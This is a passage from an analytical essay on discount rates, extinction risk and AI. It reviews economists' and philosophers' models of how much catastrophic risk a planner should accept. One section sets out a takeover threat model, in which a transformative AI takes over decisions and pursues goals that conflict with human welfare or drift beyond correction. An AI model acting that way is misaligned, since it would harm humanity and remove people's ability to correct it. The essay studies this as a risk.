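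An allowance of this kind works only for risks that the decision doesn't affect. If a planner is deciding whether to build an AI that might kill everyone, the risk from that AI belongs in the probability p of the break-even formula. Including it in the discount rate as well would count it twice. If a planner is spending money to reduce a risk, a fixed L would leave the benefit of that reduction uncounted.

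Stern's constant hazard also gives humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years, so the value of the future depends heavily on whether the hazard stays constant.

### Why uncertainty lowers the rate over time

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a planner who can't decide between two discount rates should average the weights they give to future benefits, rather than averaging the rates themselves. If rates of 1 and 4 percent are equally likely to be right, for example, the planner should average the weights implied by each rate instead of discounting at 2.5 percent.

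| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 4% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 67% | 79% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.8% | 19% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 0.67% | almost 0 | 0.34% | 1.1% |

The effective rate is the single constant rate that would produce the average weight. It starts near 2.5 percent and falls towards 1 percent, because the 4 percent case contributes almost nothing to the average far into the future. Using 2.5 percent throughout would undervalue welfare 100 years from now by a factor of more than two, and welfare 500 years from now by a factor of about 900.

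British practice follows this reasoning. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2002) proposed a discount rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and 3 percent up to year 75, then further steps down to 1 percent. The Treasury adopted a declining schedule. Under Oxera's steps, £100 in a century is worth about £5 today, compared with about £3 at a constant 3.5 percent.

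Ramsey insisted on a constant rate, and his reason still applies to a declining schedule like this one. If people today use a high rate for the next 50 years and a lower one after that, they will compare two distant generations at the low rate. When the earlier of those generations is alive, it will make the same comparison at the high rate and want to undo the plan. Weitzman's argument avoids this problem if the planner eventually learns which rate was right, because people then have a good reason to change their minds. The problem remains if a government restarts the same schedule every year without learning anything.

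### What happens to the acceptable risk

One would expect a lower discount rate to make a planner more careful about extinction. In Jones's model that holds only while AI's benefit is higher consumption. Jones takes the case where AI makes consumption infinite at once, and lowers the discount rate minus the birth rate from his baseline of 1 percent to −0.45 percent. The overall rate without AI then falls from 2 to 0.55 percent a year. His break-even risks are:

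| γ | Consumption only, overall rate 2% | Consumption only, overall rate 0.55% | Mortality halved too, baseline | Mortality halved too, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

For γ = 2, the earlier calculation at an overall rate of 0.55 percent gives welfare of 1,234 without AI and 7/0.0055, or 1,273, with infinite consumption, so the break-even risk is 3.1 percent. With ordinary growth, people in later centuries would be close to the maximum level of welfare anyway. A lower rate gives those people more weight, so extinction would destroy more welfare on either path, and AI would add proportionally less to the total. The break-even risk therefore approaches zero as the overall rate does.

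Halving mortality reverses this. It lowers the overall rate on the AI path from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, so welfare there becomes 7/0.0005, or 14,000. The break-even risk is 1 − 1,234/14,000, or 91 percent, so a planner who cares a great deal about the future would accept up to a 91 percent chance of extinction.

Much of that figure comes from people who would not otherwise be born. If births per person stay constant, halving the death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, forever. After 1,000 years there would be about 148 times as many people as on the path without AI. This planner counts years of life regardless of who lives them. If births fell enough to keep the population on the same path in both cases, the planner would therefore see no gain from lower mortality, and the break-even risk would return to 3.1 percent. The 91 percent also depends on how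 close to zero Jones set the overall rate on the AI path. With −0.3 percent in place of −0.45, the break-even risk would be 72 percent.

The surprising result that less discounting raises the acceptable risk still holds in Jones's example with a fixed number of births each year, which removes the endless population growth, but the rise is far smaller. Suppose everyone, including people now alive, lives to 200 instead of 100, and every year of life is equally good. The population then rises steadily for a century and levels off at twice its old size. The break-even risk is 30 percent with pure time preference of 2 percent, 39 percent with 1 percent, and 49 percent with 0.1 percent. It rises because most of the extra years come late, and its limit is the 50 percent Jones found with no discounting.

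Discounting theory was not designed to compare futures with different numbers of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* points out that Ramsey took future numbers of people as given. Greaves adds that anyone who uses the standard sum of discounted welfare to compare populations of different sizes has accepted total utilitarianism, which counts added people in full. Extinction and longer lives both change how many people there are, so Jones's result depends on total utilitarianism at least as much as on the discount rate.

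Weitzman's point about averaging also applies here. Suppose a planner with γ = 2 is equally unsure between overall discount rates of 2 and 0.55 percent, and AI brings only consumption gains. Averaging welfare across the two rates gives an acceptable risk of 4 percent, not the 5.1 percent that averaging the two acceptable risks would give, because the future counts for so much more at the lower rate that it dominates the sum.

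### A planner who faces an AI takeover

Jones treats the danger as a single event at the moment of adoption. *The Economics of p(doom)* allows for extinction that comes later, which gives the discount rate more to do. Its subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. Four probabilities lead to disaster:

- p₁, that such AI arrives
- p₂, that it then takes over the important decisions
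- p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start
- p₄, that goals which were sound at first go wrong later and nobody can correct them

The probability of doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If p₁ through p₄ are each one half, it is about 19 percent. The paper gives several such sets of numbers, chosen to match well-known people's public estimates, but only as illustrations.

AI takeover brings both faster growth and the risk of extinction. As long as people make the final decisions, they slow everything else down, and the paper assumes that growth stays at its historical rate of 1.75 percent a year. Once AI makes those decisions, growth can follow the accumulation of computing power, perhaps at 20 or 30 percent a year. But the AI might ignore people, pursue a goal that leaves out something they need to live, do slow damage through growth itself, or stop working after everyone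 has come to depend on it. For the planner, these cases differ mainly in when people die. The planner multiplies the utility of consumption at each date by the probability that humanity is still alive, discounts the result at rate ρ, and adds up the values for all dates.

If ρ is zero, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, while one that ends on any date has finite value. No amount of growth could therefore justify certain extinction, even in a billion years. If extinction is only a possibility, we can't use the sum to decide whether the risk is worth taking, because 99 percent of infinity is still infinite. Ramsey avoided infinite totals by adding up shortfalls from Bliss, but that doesn't help here because extinction leaves an infinite shortfall, so even the smallest chance of it would outweigh any benefit that eventually ends.

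With a positive ρ, the paper finds the earliest date at which the planner would accept certain extinction in return for growth, and the highest immediate risk the planner would accept if survivors are safe afterwards. These are the results for growth of 30 percent:

| γ | ρ | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable immediate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 42 years | 45% |
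| 1 | 0.2% | 267 years | 88% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 196 years | 0.28% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 3,567 years | 0.08% |
| 2 | 3% | 379 years | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 6,551 years | 0.0002% |

The paper's preferred case is γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent. (One passage misstates the acceptable risk in this case as 0.0028 percent instead of 0.28 percent.) The two results in that row express the same judgement. At 3 percent a year, everything more than 196 years away carries 0.28 percent of the total weight, so losing all of it for certain is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything today. A planner who seems extremely cautious about extinction this year would therefore accept certain extinction around 2220.

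According to the paper's text, a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. In its table, this holds for γ = 1, where faster growth keeps adding to utility forever. For γ = 1.5 and 2, greater patience lowers the acceptable risk, as Jones also finds when AI's only benefit is higher consumption. If the danger instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in the preferred case never accepts AI, because growth eventually makes extinction certain.

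The acceptable risks are so small less because of discounting than because of where the paper sets zero utility. Utility is zero when consumption is 1 unit, and the results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 units, so a life becomes worthless only when consumption falls to 1/47,000 of its present level. The table implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 when γ = 2. Jones's figure, based on wages, is 6. If we use 6 in the preferred case, the acceptable immediate risk rises from 0.28 to 16 percent, and the earliest acceptable date of extinction moves from 196 years to 63. Lowering ρ to 0.2 percent would then cut the acceptable risk to about 4 percent, so patience still makes this planner more cautious. But the claim that almost no risk is tolerable requires a value of life far above any found in the labour market. The calculation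 also leaves out longer lives, which would raise the acceptable risk further.

### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner derive the discount rate from what people believe about their chances of survival, whereas so far the planner has chosen it. In their model, humanity dies out each year with probability M, and if it survives, each person dies with probability m. People discount the future only because of these two risks.

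A selfish person discounts at roughly M + m, since it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as about themselves discounts at M alone if births replace deaths, because their descendants will enjoy whatever they save unless humanity goes extinct. Growiec and Prettner also consider the "selfish gene", which passes on only half of itself with each birth and so discounts at a rate between these two.

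With M at 0.1 percent and m at 1 percent, the selfish person discounts at about 1.1 percent a year and the family at 0.1 percent. If both come to believe that M is 1 percent, their rates rise to 2 and 1 percent. The family's rate is then ten times as high, and its weight on welfare in 50 years drops from 95 to 61 percent. This makes the family less willing to pay now for later benefits, including protection against extinction. Less protection increases the risk, which raises discount rates further. Growiec and Prettner offer this loop as one explanation of why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

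They allow one exception: people who believe a measure will lower the risk can approve it and revise M back down. This exception is broad, because anyone who proposes a measure against extinction will claim that it lowers the risk. The loop works best between different dangers. For example, someone who expects a nuclear war has less reason to pay for asteroid defence. The loop also applies to people who think nothing can be done.

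The effect on individuals is probably small. The model has no data on whether people who fear extinction save less, and the experimental average of 33 percent a year is so far above any plausible M that most impatience must have other causes. Governments are more likely to be affected, because they put an explicit number on the risk. If Treasury officials became convinced that AI might end humanity and raised L from 1 to 2 percent, every long-term project in Britain would look worse in official appraisals, including AI safety research, unless its appraisal also counted the extinction risk it removes.

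## How later risks change the value of surviving now

Preventing extinction this century saves the future humanity would otherwise lose, and the length of that future depends on the dangers of later centuries. A planner who expects every century to be as dangerous as this one should therefore expect a short future and a fairly modest gain from surviving this century. This is odd because people who think extinction is likely usually give that as their reason for spending more to prevent it.

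### The same risk in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), starts from a model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same extinction risk r, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

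V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody can cut the risk by a fraction f, but only in this century. The chance of survival rises by f × r. Survivors get this century's value v and then a future worth V, because the next generation faces the same prospects as this one. Together, v + V comes to v/r, so the act adds

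f × r × v/r = f × v

The result does not depend on the risk r. Removing the risk for one century raises humanity's chance of a future worth 5v by 20 percentage points if r is 20 percent, and its chance of a future worth 100v by 1 percentage point if r is 1 percent, so the gain is v in both cases.

A 20 percent risk every century has the same effect as discounting welfare by about 0.22 percent a year, even though this sum gives welfare the same weight whenever it occurs. Thorstad notes that people who doubt the importance of the far future could rely on that risk instead of pure time preference.

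One v is still a large amount of value. With eight billion people, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19.8 percent would be worth 8 billion years of life. Thorstad is arguing against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, so that even a minute reduction outweighs almost anything else people could do. Under constant risk, cutting this century's risk by one trillionth is worth about ten months of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

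He then tries to rescue the stronger claim by changing the model. Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further, because a cut of a tenth of a point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 percent but only 0.005v when it is 20 percent. Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 percent, permanently cutting it by one-tenth, to 18 percent, adds 0.56v, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2 percent, adds 45v.

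Later centuries may also be better than this one, or have more people. The table uses Thorstad's formulas to calculate the value of removing all risk for this century, in units of v.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to time | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| With the square of time | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| With the cube of time | 605 | 735,050 | about 750 million |

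Growth raises every figure, but raises those for low risk far more. The last row fits a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed. Thorstad doubts that this would begin soon, and a late start would lower the figures considerably. Exponential growth would be a bigger problem for his argument. If value rose by 25 percent a century, or 0.22 percent a year, it would exactly offset a 20 percent risk and the sum would be infinite. He answers that no such growth can last, since at 2.1 percent a year income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. That rules out endless growth, but a few thousand years of slow improvement would still make survival worth much more than one v.

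### If the danger passes

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation which discovers powerful technology goes through a time of perils, and either learns to control it or destroys itself. On this hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000v in expectation, made up of v for this century and 999v for later ones. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, which is worth 200v, compared with v when the risk was constant.

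The danger has to pass quickly, and the later risk has to be very low. The table again gives the value of removing all of this century's risk, in units of v, assuming a 20 percent risk in each dangerous century.

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 83 | 820 |
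| 10 | 3.6 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 30 |

(In his text, Thorstad values a cut of one tenth at 160 centuries when the danger lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.1 percent. His formula and his own table give 16.)

He compares someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend to someone with the same daily chance for a whole year. The first should do everything possible to survive Saturday. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends, whatever happens on Saturday, so might as well enjoy the day.

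The later risk of 0.01 percent in the right-hand column is a demanding assumption. Ord puts the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about that level for the next century, so human-made risks would have to disappear almost entirely.

Even a small chance that the danger will pass raises the value of removing this century's risk. If the case worth 200v has a 10 percent chance and constant risk has a 90 percent chance, removing this century's risk is worth about 21v on average. If the first case has only a 1 percent chance, the average is still about 3v. This is Weitzman's point about averaging discount rates in another form, because the hypothesis with the longest future dominates the average. Thorstad concludes that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive, but he would need to show that the hypothesis is very improbable to bring the value back to about v.

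### Gains that later events cancel

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that published estimates of the value of reducing risk confuse cumulative risk with risk per period, ignore background risk and neglect how populations change. He argues that correcting these mistakes brings the value far below the leading estimates.

It is easy to confuse cumulative risk with periodic risk. Raising humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by one in 100 million is a much larger improvement than it sounds. A billion years is ten million centuries, and for humanity to have even that small a chance of surviving them all, the risk would have to average less than about 2 in a million per century. Nobody can keep the risk that low by acting in this century alone.

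The value of removing an extinction risk from AI depends on the background risk from other dangers. Suppose AI carries a one-off extinction risk of 10 percent, and each century humanity survives has value v. If other dangers carry a 10 percent risk in every century, including this one, the future without the AI risk is worth 9v, and removing that risk is worth 0.9v. If the other dangers carry a 1 percent risk per century, removing the AI risk is worth 9.9v, and at 0.1 percent it is worth about 100v. Multiplying the 10 percent by the value of everything humanity might ever achieve assumes that nothing else will go wrong.

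A calculation that assumes every future century has as many people as the planet or the galaxy could hold gives a much larger total than one based on demographic projections, in which the human population eventually shrinks.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues more generally that an act today makes a difference to the far future only until some later event cancels that difference. If people prevent extinction now, a catastrophe that kills everyone in the year 3000 would cancel it. If people go extinct now, another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation as good as ours, which would also cancel it. In the example worth 200v, suppose the chance of such a replacement is 1 percent a century, which is surely too high. The difference between the two outcomes then shrinks by about 1.1 percent a century, and the value of the act falls from 200v to 18v.

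Extinction is far harder to reverse than most things people might do for the long term. A treaty on AI with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, for example, has about an even chance of collapsing within 35 years. Anyone who credits the treaty with benefits over millennia needs a reason to think something will replace it.

### What would have to make humanity safe

The risk per century must fall by a factor of 200 to go from 20 percent to 0.1 percent. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and sets aside a fourth.

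Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad objects that they say little about how much wiser it will get or how this would lower the risk. He tests the idea with the case of greater unity between countries. A country with 5 percent of the world's people would have 20 times as many to protect if it merged with all the others, and so at most 20 times the reason to protect them. For India and China, which each have more than 15 percent, the factor would be below seven. But this limit applies only to how much a government cares, not to how much risk it can remove. Two rivals who each build a dangerous weapon only because the other might could both stop once they trusted each other, even if neither came to care more about extinction. Supporting the hope for greater wisdom would require identifying a specific danger and a form of cooperation that has removed a similar danger before.

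Settling other planets would keep a single asteroid from wiping out humanity. However, natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk. Most of that estimate comes from engineered pandemics and AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could survive an AI able to take control of the Earth. Settlements light-years apart might have years of warning, but they are millennia in the future. For this reply to work, its supporters would have to show that self-sufficient colonies could exist within a century or two and that a pathogen or an AI couldn't follow people there.

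The third reason is that richer societies spend more on safety, which I take up below through the economists' models.

Thorstad leaves AI out. Bostrom has suggested that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other danger, but Thorstad says in a footnote that the question needs more space than a paper allows. This is the most important of the four for anyone deciding about AI, because AI would then both risk extinction and protect against other dangers. We can extend the earlier example, in which this century is worth 100 on the safer path and 150 if AI succeeds, by assuming that each later century is worth 100 and that there is no other danger this century.

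| Extinction risk in later centuries | Value of the safer path | Value if AI succeeds | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on both paths | 500 | 550 | 9% |
| 0.1% on both paths | 100,000 | 100,050 | 0.05% |
| 20% without AI, 0.1% with it | 500 | 100,050 | 99.5% |
| Without AI, 20% for one century and then 0.1%; with AI, 0.1% throughout | 80,100 | 100,050 | 20% |

The planner accepts very little risk from AI if humanity will reach a safe future anyway, but a very large risk if only AI can provide that future. If AI brings safety one century sooner, the planner accepts about as much risk as that dangerous century would have carried. The case for taking the risk therefore needs evidence that AI would greatly lower the other risks, that the reduction would last, and that people couldn't get the same protection from a later and safer AI. Showing that AI could cure pandemics or keep the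 peace isn't enough. An entity strong enough to suppress every danger could also become a tyranny that nobody can remove, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

### Why standing still is not safe

State risk, such as the danger from nuclear arsenals, lasts as long as the world has the technology. Transition risk comes once, as when somebody switches on an AI whose effects nobody can predict. Stopping technological development avoids transition risk, but in a world that already has state risk, it means living with that risk for ever.

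Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build on this difference. They object that economists usually study the trade-off between consumption and survival in settings where stagnation carries no risk. If any risky technology already exists, they argue, further development can lower risk by bringing technological solutions sooner and making society rich enough to want more safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is then typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, there is no trade-off because faster growth increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk.

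The formulas and numbers that follow come from the previous year's version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024). In its simplest model, which has only state risk, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, and technology advances through every level in turn. The cumulative hazard from any range of levels is the yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there. If a range has a hazard of 0.5 percent a year and lasts 40 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe is 18 percent. If society moves through it twice as fast, the probability falls to under 10 percent. The hazard may rise faster, which makes the acceleration look reckless to people living through it, but total risk is lower.

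Stagnation does the opposite. Even a hazard as low as Stern's 0.1 percent a year eventually makes extinction certain if it never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower then than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the shock recurred often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in nuclear war.

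This argument doesn't show that the future will be safe, because catastrophe is certain at any speed if the hazard never falls towards zero. The paper's reason for expecting the hazard to fall is based on wealth.

### Why richer societies buy more safety

In the second model, technology A sets how much society could consume, and society chooses the share x that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous processes. The hazard rate is

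δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. A 1 percent advance in technology raises the hazard by α percent, and a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by β percent. The model requires β to be larger than α, so that society can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety.

While people are poor, an extra dollar does them a lot of good and the future they might lose is worth less, so the planner gives up no consumption to reduce the hazard, which rises with technology. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and their lives become more valuable. Past a certain point, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, as they do when pollution first increases with income and later declines.

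Whether humanity survives in the long run depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so further consumption adds less and less while staying alive remains valuable. The planner then spends enough on safety to keep the cumulative hazard finite. With log utility (γ = 1), the hazard still falls, but only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually occurs.

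The paper's illustration sets γ at 1.5, both technology growth and the planner's discount rate at 2 percent a year, and today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year to match Stern's figure. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving for good is about 65 percent. The formulas imply that in the long run the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year and consumption grows by 0.8 percent instead of 2, so more than half of all growth goes to safety. A ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

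The planner who achieves this doesn't care much about the distant future. Making society permanently richer has roughly the same effect on its safety policy as lowering its discount rate by the same proportion. Expecting faster growth also gives people today more reason to protect the future, since it makes that future more valuable.

Thorstad considers an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner, one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has two main doubts about it. The first is that consumption causes the risk in that version, whereas pessimists worry about technology. The later model lets the hazard depend directly on technology, which its authors believe answers this doubt. It is harder to answer his related worry that spending on safety doesn't always make people safer, and that safety technologies can themselves be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes research into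 deflecting asteroids because the same methods could steer one towards the Earth. In the model, the condition that β exceeds α rules out such problems. If β were smaller, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to nothing. Thorstad's second main doubt is whether real societies would spend as much on safety as the model's ideal planner does.

### When faster growth raises the risk

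The result fails if policy doesn't respond to the danger. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's January 2025 slides, safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x, which safety measures reduce, equals 1/(1 + t)². If technology stays at A = 1, cumulative hazard is 1 and humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, the chance is 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the chance is zero. Stagnation is the safest path here because it gives regulators and safety researchers time to catch up.

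Transition risk can also overturn the result. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the pace of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the pace halves the time needed for a given set of experiments. If ζ is 1, it also doubles the yearly hazard, so the total risk doesn't change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's models of AI have this property. Faster development lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

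The December 2025 version combines the two kinds of risk. According to a passage from it quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that the hazard rises more than proportionally. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. In an invented example, a dangerous stretch of technology takes 50 years at the present pace, and state risk is 0.1 percent a year throughout. Transition risk adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.10 at the present pace, and ζ is 2.

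| Pace of development | Hazard from state risk | Hazard from transition risk | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the present pace | 0.50 | 0.01 | 40% |
| Half | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.7 times | 0.07 | 0.07 | 13% |
| Present pace | 0.05 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Double | 0.025 | 0.20 | 20% |

2PM concludes from the paper that slowing technological progress usually increases the total danger, but the quoted passage doesn't support that. If the safest rate of progress is above zero, stopping for ever isn't the safest choice, but the world could still be moving faster or slower than the safest rate now. In the table, slowing from double the present pace to the present pace lowers the total risk by six percentage points, while slowing to a tenth of the present pace is the worst option.

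A good policy response makes speed less dangerous. Once society is giving up consumption for safety, the 2024 version finds that a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the paper's illustrative values. But this generous threshold depends on the assumption that one safety measure covers all simultaneous experiments. This is true of testing waste water for new pathogens, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy. The authors say their analysis is not a thorough study of transition risk.

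### How far AI fits the model

AI probably brings both transition risks and state risks. Building the first system that could overpower humanity is a transition risk, and the authors' slides give a similar example, an AI with unknown but immediate effects. Once many people have an AI that can help them design a pathogen, the danger continues every year, which makes it a state risk. The case for faster progress applies only to this second danger, and only if further progress would end it.

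There is reason to think that ζ is above 1 for AI. Finding out why a model misbehaves, testing a remedy and writing a law all take time, and much of that time doesn't shrink when companies release models faster. If companies double the pace and the amount of safety work stays the same, each model gets half the scrutiny. But AI may also speed up safety work, which could then keep pace with releases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat ζ as a free parameter, so their model doesn't determine whether it is above 1.

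The assumption about policy looks weaker still. The planner in the model weighs the danger to everybody, but a company or country that races ahead bears only part of the loss if things go wrong. Thorstad argues that safety in general is a global public good, which countries would rather leave others to provide. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even at an ordinary discount rate. The Kuznets curve also depends on society still being able to adopt safety measures once it is rich enough to want them. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that with AI this may never happen, if an AI's goals become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk.

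We can also conclude little from this result about slowing AI alone, because it concerns accelerating all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for making pathogens may do more good than changing the overall pace of technology. They add that their paper is not an argument against regulating how people use risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

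Their argument against halting technological progress is strongest when the halt is permanent. At the level of risk they assume for today, stopping all progress for ten years would add about one percentage point of catastrophe risk. Pausing only AI for that long would probably add less risk, because work on vaccines and other defences could continue, so the pause would improve humanity's chances if it reduced the risk from AI by even one percentage point.

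## Whose lives count in the loss from extinction

Nearly all the value of survival in Thorstad's models comes from people who have not been born. If humanity dies out, those people will never exist, so they cannot miss the lives they might have had. Philosophers disagree about whether their absence would be a loss, and the acceptable risk from AI can differ by a factor of more than a hundred depending on the answer.

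In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would consider the difference between peace and the first war greater, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". His reason was that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, while the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion. If that whole possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed so far.

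With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills another 80 million. If everyone has 40 years left, the victims of the smaller war lose about 317 billion years of life, and the last 80 million people lose 3.2 billion. But suppose the survivors of the smaller war would have rebuilt civilisation and had a trillion descendants, each living for 80 years. The larger war also prevents those 80 trillion years of life, so the difference in years lost between the two wars is about 250 times the difference between peace and the smaller war.

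Parfit pointed out that people could share his view without caring about the sum of happiness. Some think science, the arts and progress towards a just world matter most. They would also see extinction as far worse than the smaller war, because the greatest achievements in these areas would probably come in later centuries.

### How the public judges the two wars

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the smaller death toll to 80 percent, which made recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst, which were no catastrophe, 80 percent of people dying, and everyone dying. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second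 outcomes or between the second and third.

Each participant saw one of up to five versions. One was about zebras instead of people, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its members and go on to a long future. A fourth described that future as very long and better than today in every way. The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater.

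| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855, but the student sample had only 196 and the last group only 71. Parfit was right that most of the public would disagree with him, even though the 80 percent version should have made it easier to agree. If only deaths matter, the first difference is four times the second in that version and 99 times the second in his.

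Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra version supports the first half of this, but the sterility version does so only in Britain, since the American increase from 19 to 29 percent was not statistically significant. The jump after the reminder is harder to interpret. Participants who saw the reminder learned that humanity could recover, which some of those who saw the basic version may have doubted, and they may have guessed from it which answer the researchers wanted. Even so, half the British participants and most of the Americans who saw it did not think the second difference was greater, so forgetting the long term can't explain all of the disagreement with Parfit.

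*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys in which 66 to 70 percent of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad, while 21 to 27 percent called it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The median American thought extinction would have to be 30 percent likely this century before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the Chinese median was 40 percent.

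In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked some participants about a risk to a city of a million people before asking about humanity. This lowered the median threshold for humanity from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it didn't change how participants divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes changed neither the threshold nor participants' priorities. These experiments therefore give no evidence that a planner who multiplies small probabilities by vast populations is applying the public's own values more carefully.

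### The total view

In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord set out the main theories of how to value a population. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Creating a happy person is therefore as good as raising an existing person's welfare by the amount the new person would have.

We can measure the loss from extinction in years of life at today's ordinary quality. The eight billion people alive have 320 billion life-years left, and the trillion possible descendants would have 80 trillion. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 3.2 billion life-years if only existing people count, and about 800 billion on the total view.

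The trillion figure is an illustration. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, with a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth only about 32 billion life-years.

Whose lives count affects a gamble just as much. Suppose AI would either kill everyone at once or give each living person 80 more years instead of 40, and that later generations would live equally well with or without it. A planner who counts only existing people compares 320 billion life-years with 640 billion, so the break-even risk is 50 percent. A planner who takes the total view compares 80.32 trillion with 80.64 trillion, so the break-even risk is 0.4 percent.

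The standard objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If welfare simply adds up, then for any population of very happy people, a far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. On this view, a hundred trillion future lives, each with slightly more than a hundredth of the welfare of an ordinary one, would be better than our trillion ordinary lives.

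Rejecting this is harder than it looks. Parfit's mere addition paradox leads to it by small steps, to which we can attach some numbers:

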